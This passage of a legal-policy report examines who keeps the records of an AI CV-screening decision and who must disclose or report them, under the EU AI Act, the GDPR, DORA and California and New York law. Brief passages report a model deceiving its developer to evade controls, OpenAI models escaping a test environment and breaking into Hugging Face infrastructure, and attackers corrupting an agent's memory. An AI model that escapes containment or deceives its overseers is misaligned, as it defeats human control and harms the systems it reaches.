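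Some usage rules also limit how a customer can investigate. OpenAI prohibits attempts to extract protected reasoning by getting round its safeguards, so a firm holding an encrypted block from the clerk's request would breach its contract if it tried to trick the model into revealing the contents. The policy also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", but allows model evaluation and benchmarking. Resending one CV 50 times to measure the spread of scores looks like evaluation. Sending thousands of invented CVs to provoke discriminatory replies might count as unsolicited safety testing, so a cautious firm would ask OpenAI first.

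### Where the AI Act requires cooperation

The Act has two rules on cooperation between companies. Article 25(2) applies when one company takes over the system provider's role from another, for instance when an employer starts scoring CVs with a general chatbot that wasn't built for that. Article 25(4) applies when a system provider buys a component from another company, as the software firm does when it calls a model through an API. Both are part of the high-risk rules, which start to apply to recruitment in December 2027.

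Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider owes help that includes documentation, known failure modes and technical access, according to the official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the chatbot's maker knew that its file reader sometimes skipped pages and told the employer, the employer would know to check for missing pages, but it still wouldn't have the text that the chatbot received on the day.

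The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk use, so a chatbot company might cite its usage policy to argue that it is exempt. Anthropic's policy would support this argument poorly, because it explains how to use Claude for screening candidates. OpenAI's ban on unreviewed automation doesn't rule out high-risk use either, since a tool with a human reviewer can still be high-risk.

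OpenAI has a somewhat better argument in another part of its policy, which forbids evaluating or classifying people based on their personal traits, including by profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling broadly enough to cover automated assessments of work performance. But the same policy treats reviewed employment decisions as acceptable. The two rules together are ambiguous at best, and the exception applies only if the provider was clear.

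A policy that permits screening could mean that the chatbot company remains the system provider. The Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An employer could argue that a company which publishes conditions for using its chatbot to reject candidates already intends it for that use. The employer would then not have changed the intended purpose, and the logging duties would stay with the chatbot company. The company would reply that a usage policy sets limits on customers and doesn't describe a product. No court has decided this question.

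### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) is more relevant to the clerk's case. As CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the supplier will give so that the provider can comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The maker of an open model can therefore be required to make such an agreement with the software firm even if it is exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53.

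CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, notes that the Act doesn't specify further what the parties must exchange. A model provider could argue that its online terms and public documentation are already a written agreement, but the help they promise mainly concerns personal data and security, and they don't set out what the model provider will do when a system provider has to investigate a wrong decision.

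The software firm's best argument for getting more information from the model provider is its duty to investigate serious incidents. If the likely cause lies inside the provider's service, the firm can't investigate properly without the model version, the provider's filter results, and perhaps a record of where the request went. These look like "necessary" information. The argument is weaker for the firm's ordinary logging duty, which covers only logs under its control. Even in an investigation, an agreement to share records helps little unless it also requires the provider to keep them.

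Standard contract terms would help small software firms, which have little bargaining power with model companies. According to the copy of Article 25(4) on myctrl.tools, the AI Office "may" develop voluntary model terms for these contracts. If it does, it must publish them free of charge and consider the needs of particular sectors, so a version for recruitment is possible. The article sets no deadline, and companies could ignore the terms.

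An employer that builds its own tool is the system provider, so Article 25(4) entitles it to an agreement with the model company. An employer that buys the tool has to rely on what the software firm obtains.

### Controllers and processors

Data protection law divides companies differently, into *controllers*, which decide why and how to use personal data, and *processors*, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. In the clerk's case, the employer is normally a controller and the software firm is its processor. OpenAI and Anthropic describe themselves in their addenda as processors for their customers.

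This affects who is responsible for the records. A processor that receives a request from the clerk generally passes it back to its customer, and both addenda provide for this. A processor also isn't supposed to keep personal data for its own purposes. OpenAI's addendum makes the customer responsible for settings such as retention periods, so if a record was deleted because the software firm chose a short period, OpenAI can say that it followed instructions.

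The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), doubts that developers of closed models can always be processors. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, it says that a company's role depends on the facts, whatever role the contract assigns. The developer of a closed model has usually chosen the training data, the design and the safeguards, and those choices limit how the model can handle data when a customer uses it. The ICO therefore thinks the developer and customer are more likely to be *joint controllers*, who must agree which of them is responsible for what.

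The ICO had consulted on this view in August 2024 and received 16 responses. Five of the seven survey respondents agreed with its analysis, but the sample is too small to show much. The ICO kept its position, although technology companies and trade bodies mostly objected that developers have too little influence over a customer's use to be controllers of it. One trade body also warned that joint control could slow replies to people who ask for their data, and that a dominant company could push its duties onto the weaker one.

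The ICO also holds that a developer that uses customers' data for its own purposes, such as improving its models, is a controller for that use. The same reasoning might extend to the copy that a model provider keeps to detect misuse, because the provider chooses to keep it, sets the period and decides what counts as misuse. But checking for abuse is arguably part of running the service safely for the customer. If the provider is a controller of that copy, the clerk could ask it without going through two other companies. The ICO's view doesn't bind EU regulators, and it is an assessment of common practices, not a ruling on any named provider.

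When a cloud host runs the model, the model provider may have no prompts or outputs to keep. Anthropic (2024) said in its terms for Claude on Google's cloud that it received usage data, such as volumes, but did not expect access to prompts or outputs.

### Stronger terms for banks

Financial companies have rights that the clerk's employer lacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and many other financial firms. It requires their contracts with technology suppliers to include certain clauses. The supplier must help when an incident affects its service, free or at a price fixed in advance, and must cooperate with the firm's regulators. The contract must also ensure that the firm can recover its data in an accessible format when the contract ends.

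If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank and its regulator must also have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and can take copies of relevant documents. A yearly audit limited to personal data would fall well short of that. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans therefore has much stronger audit rights than an employer that uses the same model to sort CVs. The bank may not have these rights for its recruitment software, because hiring is unlikely to count as a critical or important function.

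DORA provides only limited evidence about AI decisions. It focuses on whether systems are secure and keep working, so its definition of an incident fits a data leak or an outage much better than a plausible but wrong score. Audit rights also give access only to records that exist, and DORA doesn't require model providers to save each prompt. It does show that lawmakers can require suppliers to accept inspection as a condition of selling to a whole industry.

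### How much access is reasonable?

Model providers have good reasons to limit access to their records. An inspector searching a shared server for one customer's request might see another customer's medical questions. Detailed records of filters would help people who want to evade them. Providers hide a model's readable reasoning because it could help a competitor train its own model. A provider with many customers also can't host a separate inspection for each, but one independent audit report can serve them all. Many customers also want the provider to keep less data.

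Customers carry most of the responsibility under these contracts. They must judge whether outputs are suitable, arrange human review and cover claims about their applications, and under the AI Act some will also have to investigate incidents. They can't do that well without knowing which model produced a reply or whether a filter altered it, and an independent report on the provider's security doesn't include that information.

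The providers' objections to server inspections and to releasing hidden reasoning are persuasive. Their objections are much weaker against a short receipt for a customer's own request, listing the exact model version, an identifier for the serving configuration and any filter verdict. The receipt would contain nothing about other customers, and the provider could send it automatically with the reply, so scale would hardly matter. Including the filter verdict carries some risk because people could use it to test what gets through, but the provider could limit it to a broad category. The customer would store the receipt, and the provider could delete its own copy as it does now.

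### A record clause for the employer

The employer's best chance is its contract with the software firm, because that firm has the parsed CV. A plainly worded clause might read as follows.

1. For every application that the tool scores, the supplier saves the text it sent to the model, the instructions and documents that went with it, the model name and settings, the time, the reply as it arrived, the score it displayed, and the model provider's reference number for the request.
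2. The supplier keeps these records for 12 months and then deletes them. If the employer reports a complaint, the supplier keeps that applicant's records until the employer releases them.
3. The supplier sends the employer a readable copy within five working days of a request, at no extra charge.
4. Within one working day of a complaint, the supplier asks the model provider and any cloud host in writing to preserve their records of the request. It passes on the answer, including a refusal.
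5. The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes the parser, the instructions or the model, and keeps the old parser and instructions for 12 months. If somebody else changes the model, the supplier tells the employer as soon as it finds out.
6. Before the contract ends, the supplier hands over all records that are still within the 12 months.

The 12 months match how long this employer keeps applications. An employer in California would need four years for records that the state's rules cover. Either way, the employer would have to justify the extra copy of each CV under any applicable data protection law and tell applicants about it. Public bodies can start from the EU's voluntary model clauses for buying AI. The version for high-risk systems follows the Act's requirements, including record-keeping.

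Under this clause, the parsed text would still exist in month 7 and would show that a page was missing. The old parser would also be available, so the software firm could run the PDF through it again and find out whether other applicants had lost pages.

The clause couldn't bind the model provider, which isn't a party to it. Item 4 only requires the software firm to ask, and by month 7 there would probably be nothing left to preserve. The clause also couldn't secure a readable version of the hidden reasoning, the exact serving configuration or a rerun on a retired model. To get any of those, the software firm would need its own agreement with the model provider. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer's amendment counts only if both companies sign it.

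If the software firm saved nothing despite its promise, the employer could claim damages, probably up to a cap, but would still not have the parsed CV. A sensible employer would therefore test the clause in the first month by asking for the records of a few randomly chosen applications. It would also have to keep its own record of what the recruiter did, since no supplier can show whether the recruiter opened the clerk's CV outside the tool before rejecting it.

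## How incident reports travel and where they stop

A good contract can get the employer a copy of the clerk's parsed CV, but the EU AI Act has a separate procedure for alerting regulators to the problem. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the employer must tell the software firm and the authorities, and the software firm must file a report and investigate. Nobody has to tell the model provider, which may delete its copy of the request before the report is due.

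### Would the clerk's rejection count?

The Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
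- serious harm to property or the environment

The clerk's rejection could only count as a breach of fundamental rights. The Act doesn't explicitly require such a breach to be serious, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* would limit mandatory reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". The Commission fears that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples of reportable cases include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

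The missing page easily meets the draft's other tests. Under the draft, a malfunction is any function that doesn't perform as intended. It causes a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it, even if a person acted on the output before the harm occurred. But a failure that affects one clerk isn't large-scale, so nobody would have to report it if the parser failed on only one PDF.

If the parser instead drops the second page of every long CV, the tool rejects older people more often, and EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment. This failure looks reportable, although the draft gives no figure for "large scale".

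The employer may also not know how widespread the fault is. It might notice three puzzling rejections without knowing that each of the software firm's 200 customers has three. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask, but do not answer, how to count harm from one model spread across many separate deployments. For a screening tool, the answer could determine whether anyone has to report the fault.

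### From the employer to the regulator

Under Article 26(5), once the employer has identified a serious incident, it must immediately inform the software firm, and then any importer or distributor and the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. In the European Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours.

Article 73 then requires the software firm to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The firm must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the firm becomes aware of the incident.

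| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. The faulty parser might count as one if the software firm has customers in enough countries.

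A firm may have to report sooner if it finds a causal link, but it can't delay the report past the 15-day limit to look for one. If the firm concludes on day 4 that its parser probably caused the rejections, it has to report then. If it is still unsure on day 15, it has to report anyway, but it can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. A firm might argue that its 15 days hadn't started, because an event is only a serious incident if the AI system led to the harm, and it didn't know that yet. Missing logs would make this easier to argue. The argument is weaker after a death, because the Act requires the firm to report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

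If the employer can't reach the software firm, the Article 73 duties pass to the employer. Under the draft guidance, a firm counts as unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours. The employer would then have to report and investigate, probably without the parsed text, because only the software firm has it.

After reporting, the software firm must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates to the components involved and changes to log files as possible alterations. An engineer who finds the fault in the parser should therefore hold back the fix until the firm has told the authority. The Act doesn't require the authority's permission, so the firm could send the notice and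 install the fix on the same day.

The ban protects only some of the evidence. It restricts changes a firm makes while investigating, so it may not stop a scheduled deletion of old logs. It also doesn't bind the model provider, which could retire the model in the same week. A careful software firm would stop its own deletions and save a copy of the old parser as soon as the employer called.

The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission and, in a case like this one, the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

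### Which duties already apply

The delay to the log-keeping duties also covers Article 26(5), so an employer that uses a recruitment tool won't have to tell anyone about a serious incident until 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't cover Article 73, which requires the software firm to report serious incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page both give that article's starting date as 2 August 2026. Until December 2027, the software firm may therefore have to report incidents that its customers don't have to tell it about.

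Even the software firm's duty is open to dispute. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a recruitment tool high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The firm could argue that no recruitment tool is legally high-risk before December 2027. An authority could reply that lawmakers did not postpone Article 73, and can't have intended it to take effect in August 2026 with almost nothing to apply to. The firm's argument fits the wording somewhat better, but relying on it would be risky.

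The guidance is also unsettled. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* said that a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. In late May 2026, the Commission's page still offered only the draft, in which some lists end in empty brackets and a sentence about certification bodies is incomplete. The 24-hour limits and the "large scale" test both come from this draft, so neither is settled law.

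### The separate route for powerful models

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have their own reporting rule. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This rule has applied since August 2025.

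The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so model providers have to look elsewhere for a definition that fits models. The Commission has published guidelines on how it applies the term. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers incident reports in its Commitment 9, and Pustozerova and colleagues call it the most operationally detailed EU instrument on the subject. They note that the Code acknowledges that a company can't reconstruct all the information about an incident afterwards, which was also a problem in the clerk's case.

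The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models, separate from the draft template for high-risk systems. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance could matter to a company whose lawyers expect a claim.

### Where the two routes fail to meet

The employer informs the software firm and the national authority. The software firm reports to the national authority, and the model provider reports to the AI Office. The employer has no express duty to tell the model provider, and Articles 55 and 73 don't require the software firm and the model provider to tell each other. If a fault on the model provider's servers caused the tool's low scores, the model provider could go on deleting the decisive records without knowing that anyone was investigating.

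Both sets of reports reach the same institution, because national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident. But no rule requires anyone to then ask the model provider to preserve its records. A national authority that can't finish its investigation without information about the model may ask the AI Office to obtain it, but only after making all appropriate efforts to get it itself. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. In that time, a model provider that deletes records after 30 days would delete any remaining copy of the original request to the model, unless someone had asked it not to.

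The July amendments let the AI Office order a company to keep data and documents, but only for systems the Office itself supervises. In the clerk's case, the tool and the model come from different companies, so the Office couldn't use this power to make the model provider keep its copy.

It could do so if the model company sold the finished recruitment tool. The company would then send its incident reports to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. If the clerk applied for a job in Spain and the company's representative was in Ireland, the information would go to the Irish authority.

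In the ordinary three-company arrangement, the software firm can email the model provider on the first day. The reporting rules don't require the provider to save its copy of the records in response, though the contract between the two companies could.

### The faulty parser as a dated timeline

Suppose all the rules for recruitment apply and the tool scores the clerk's batch on 1 March 2028. The parser loses the second page of every long CV. The model provider deletes its copy after 30 days, and the software firm keeps its log for the six-month minimum. The log includes the parsed text, though the Act doesn't clearly require it to. The employer keeps applications for a year.

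In one version, a recruiter who knows several of the rejected applicants notices the pattern on 13 March. In the other, the employer first compares rejection rates by age on 2 October. In both versions, the employer tells the software firm the next day, and the firm takes all the time it is allowed.

| Step | Noticed on 13 March | Noticed on 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Employer tells the software firm | 14 March | 3 October |
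| Report due if the infringement is widespread (2 days) | 16 March | 5 October |
| Report due if somebody had died (10 days) | 24 March | 13 October |
| Report due in other cases (15 days) | 29 March | 18 October |
| Authority's seven days end | 5 April | 25 October |
| AI Office's 30 days end, if the authority asks for help that day | 5 May | 24 November |

| Record | When it may disappear | Noticed on 13 March | Noticed on 2 October |
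|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's copy of the request and reply | By 31 March 2028 | Survives the 15-day limit by two days at most; gone before the authority's seven days end | Gone six months before anyone noticed |
| Software firm's log | From 1 September 2028 | Available at every step | May be gone a month before anyone noticed |
| Employer's CVs, scores and rejections | From 1 March 2029 | Available at every step | Available at every step |
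| Technical documentation | Ten years after the tool's release | Available at every step | Available at every step |

In the March version, the authority could arrive too late to get the model provider's copy even if the software firm met every deadline. Losing that copy wouldn't matter much here, because the firm's log shows the missing pages, but it would be serious if the fault lay in the model provider's service.

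In the October version, the clerk's own record may be gone, but the authority could still prove the pattern. A six-month log would still hold requests from early April onwards, and if the firm didn't repair the parser until May, the April requests would show the same missing pages. The clerk would have good evidence that the tool dropped pages from long CVs that spring, but would have to infer that it did so on 1 March.

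Pustozerova and colleagues describe attackers who corrupt an agent's stored memory gradually, and warn that logs kept for only six months may be deleted before anyone recognises the attack. The reporting deadline wouldn't help, because the reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident.

### Harms that nobody has to report

If the parser fails only once, the clerk's employer has no serious incident to report. From December 2027, however, it will have a weaker duty under Article 26(5), which can apply before any applicant is harmed. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the software firm or distributor and the authority, and stop using the tool. A recruiter's discovery that the parser often loses pages might trigger this duty, but one corrupted PDF probably wouldn't.

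Article 73 also doesn't cover systems outside the high-risk categories, however bad the result. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If a bank's fraud detector wrongly freezes a customer's account and the customer can't pay for urgent medicine, Article 73 doesn't require a report. The same is true if somebody dies after following advice from a general chatbot with no high-risk purpose. The model provider might have to report the death under Article 55, but only if the model has systemic risk and the provider learns what happened.

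Even a conscientious provider can't rely on automatic monitoring to detect unfair decisions. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. The analysis covers service faults, so the share could be quite different for unfair decisions. A server that stops responding usually sets off an alarm, but a score of 42 for a good candidate looks like any other score. The applicant is the person most likely to notice the problem but has no role in the reporting procedure.

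Near misses get even less attention. If the recruiter had opened the clerk's PDF, seen the second page and corrected the score, the parser would still have failed, but the failure wouldn't have counted as a serious incident under the Act, whose definition requires actual harm. Aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses because the same fault may hurt somebody next time. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. However, if an authority received a report about every misread PDF, it would soon have too many to read.

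### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to report incidents. New York has a 72-hour limit for reporting, and Illinois will have the same one, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which compares the deadlines.

| | EU, high-risk systems | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
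|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | System provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| How fast | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours |
| What a deployer must do | Tell the system provider and the authority | Nothing | Nothing |
| When it applies | Article 73 since August 2026; deployers of recruitment tools from December 2027 | Already in force | From the start of 2027 |

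Both states use essentially the same definition of a *critical safety incident*. It covers death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers may therefore have to report such deception before any harm occurs, which the EU definition doesn't require.

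An earlier version of New York's law had a much higher threshold. Sidhu and colleagues report that it tied incidents to harms such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Even the present threshold doesn't come close to covering the clerk's case. A tool could reject older applicants across California without producing a critical safety incident. The state's employment regulations would still require the employer to keep its records for four years, but not to send them to anyone.

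The short reporting deadlines in these laws are therefore of little use to a deployer. New York's 72-hour deadline may get information about a dangerous model to a regulator quickly, but a screening firm won't learn from it that the model behind its tool had been performing badly. The laws were written for catastrophes, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not covering employment disputes. But a company would be wrong to assume that complying with SB 53 gives it an incident procedure for its customers.

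### Uncertainty about what is reportable

Companies and regulators have had trouble deciding what to report, even after dramatic events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but legal commentators disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably didn't cover it, because nobody died and none of the other listed harms clearly occurred. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding.

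California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That same month, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the AI Office on another security incident, and said the Act was not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

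*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. A working reporting system would already have supplied these basic facts. If large companies with specialist lawyers can't agree with regulators on the reporting threshold even when the incident is a break-in, a small screening firm will find it harder still to decide whether several hundred unusual scores amount to a breach of fundamental rights.

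### What a report should contain

An incident report can arrive on time but lack the detail an investigator needs to find the cause. An authority that read "The tool gave inaccurate scores to some applicants" would know that something was wrong, but not whether the parser or the model was at fault.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and works back to the information needed to check them. The approach comes from aviation and other fields that trace accidents through a chain of causes. The paper groups these causes into three types. System factors include training data, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, the ordinary code that passes information to and from the model. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures in how the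 agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

In one of their examples, which resembles the clerk's case, a customer support agent usually looks up a person's order history and gives good advice. Sometimes a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone reading only the conversation could easily conclude that the model was careless. A log of the failed lookup would show that the model never received the history.

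Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools. They separate what should go into the report from what companies should keep and provide if an investigator asks. This division is sensible because a full log may contain private data that most readers of the report don't need. They also explain that public databases of AI incidents can't provide enough information for an investigation, because contributions are voluntary and so usually lack sensitive material such as a model's reasoning.

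An adequate report on the faulty parser could be fairly short. It would state when the fault began and ended, which parser version was running, how many CVs it affected, which model the tool requested, and how the employers used the scores. The firm would keep the original and parsed text of each CV for the investigator. The authority could judge the scale of the fault from the report alone, and use the stored text to check the firm's explanation.

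Sidhu and colleagues add that an investigator should be able to see organisational information: changes made after release, who approved them, which risks the company had accepted, and how staff were supposed to raise problems. If the software firm's support team had received four complaints about missing pages in February, the parser log wouldn't show them, but they would be an important part of the explanation. The paper also offers a reporting template, because existing schemes collect different details, which makes incidents hard to compare.

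Incidents involving agents need longer reports. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what to record when somebody attacks an agent. They want the whole sequence of steps, including tool calls, messages between agents, and every read from or write to the agent's memory. They would also record which agent delegated work to which, since an attack may enter through one agent and cause damage through another. If those agents run on different companies' computers, their clocks may not match, and an investigator could put the steps in the wrong order.

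The experts warned that a report this detailed could leak private data or trade secrets, and that attackers might target the reporting system. There is also no agreement on the report's purpose. A report that helps engineers reproduce a fault may not meet a court's standard of proof, which may require evidence that nobody altered the logs.

No one has yet shown that any of these lists helps investigators find the right cause more often. The lists come from analogies with other industries, reviews of existing rules and expert judgement. In a simple trial, researchers could plant known faults in a screening tool, give different investigators reports of different lengths, and see which investigators find the faults.

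A reporting template cannot recover records that a company has already deleted. GovAI wants lawmakers to specify what data frontier developers must preserve and what they must report. For the clerk's tool, a similar rule would have to cover the software firm's parser log, and any duty to preserve the model provider's copy would have to begin before day 30.

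## What affected people and courts can obtain

Incident reports go to regulators, so the clerk may never see one. To learn where the score of 42 came from, the clerk has to ask the employer and, if the answer is poor, complain to an authority or sue. The EU's AI Act and its older data protection law each include a right to an explanation, which could help.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

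The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current wording of the new right to an explanation. A person may ask for one if a deployer made a decision about them based on output from a system in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The clerk wouldn't have to prove discrimination before asking.

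The employer has to answer because it is the deployer, and Article 86 puts no duty on the software firm or the model provider. The employer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It might write that a tool scored the CV 42 out of 100, mostly for lack of payroll experience, and that it rejects everyone below 60. That would probably be enough, and the employer could write it without knowing that the parser had lost a page. Mahale points out that the explanation doesn't have to cover how the system produced its output.

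The Act's preamble is slightly narrower than the article, because Recital 171, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. An employer that treats the score as one of five factors might use that word to argue that its decision isn't covered, but an employer that rejects a whole batch of applicants by score can't.

### Has the right begun to apply?

Mahale argues that the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, while the log duties that could support it do not apply until 2 December 2027. The dates are correct. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the delay covers three sections of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

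But Article 86 has the same weakness as the incident-reporting duty in Article 73, because the delay also covers the high-risk classification in Article 6. The European Commission told member states in December 2025 that until Article 6 applies, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no "practical effect". It said this in slides included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The slides aren't binding and described a proposal, but the final law postponed the classification rules too, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms.

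A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that the list can be read without Article 6. Even then, Article 111(2) is a serious obstacle because it exempts tools already on the market. The exemption covers employers as well as software firms, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, its cut-off has moved with the new deadline. Every recruitment tool in use today reached the market before that deadline, December 2027. On this reading, the clerk's employer owes no explanation under Article 86 now, and might still owe none in 2028 if the software firm does not change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

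The text therefore supports the Commission's view over Mahale's, although a court could disagree. Some people may have been told that the starting date is 2 August, which is the date given in the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), published before the delay.

Data protection law still creates a mismatch between rights and records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to information about automated decisions since 2018, but the AI Act's duties to keep logs have yet to begin. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the clerk should start with the GDPR anyway.

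### When the score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person subject to such a decision can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a hiring case, the employer might say that a recruiter made the decision, and the software firm might say that it only supplied a number.

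The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar pair of answers in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit case usually known as SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

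The Court found that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. The calculation was automated, and it affected the woman significantly because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

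The Court was also worried about a gap in protection for applicants. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the information it held, because it hadn't decided anything. The bank might have to explain the refusal, but it generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

The clerk's case fits this reasoning well, since the employer rejected everyone who scored below 60. But the result in SCHUFA depended on evidence that banks nearly always followed the score. A log of what the recruiters did could therefore help either side. If it showed them regularly opening low-scoring CVs and changing the outcome, the score would look less like the decision.

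The ruling doesn't automatically entitle the clerk to information from the software firm. The right to information applies against the controller, and a screening firm is normally the employer's processor, whereas SCHUFA ran its own scoring business. The employer would have to get the details from the firm and pass them on. If the firm kept its own profiles of applicants and reused them for other customers, it would be much more like SCHUFA, and the clerk could ask it directly.

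The Court's reasoning is harder to extend to the model provider. The provider's server generated the number 42, but the software firm wrote the instructions and the employer set the pass mark. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, but it didn't turn processors into controllers. The worry about a gap still applies, because the employer can't say which model version ran or whether a filter altered the reply. If EU regulators shared the ICO's view that developers of closed models are often joint controllers, the clerk would have a fair argument for asking the model provider too.

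### What the company has to explain

The second ruling concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free online library of case law, Dun & Bradstreet then sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

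An Austrian court had already found in 2019 that the company had told CK too little. The court enforcing that finding appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after.

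Under a Court of Justice ruling, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automatically assesses someone's credit must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending an algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

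That last kind of explanation would work well for the clerk. If the employer wrote that eight years of payroll experience would have raised the score from 42 to 78, the clerk, who has eight years, would see the mistake immediately. The software firm would need to test the text that the model received in March to give that answer reliably. Without that text, the firm could describe how the tool usually works, but not the procedure it actually applied to this CV.

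The clerk can also ask for a copy of the personal data itself, which includes the parsed CV. The employer normally has a month to reply, and the model provider may have deleted its copy by then. A request sent in the first week that explicitly demands the parsed text be preserved is much more likely to succeed than one sent in the seventh month.

A company that refuses access by claiming a trade secret must still give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret. The software firm might therefore have to show a judge its system prompt even if the clerk never sees it.

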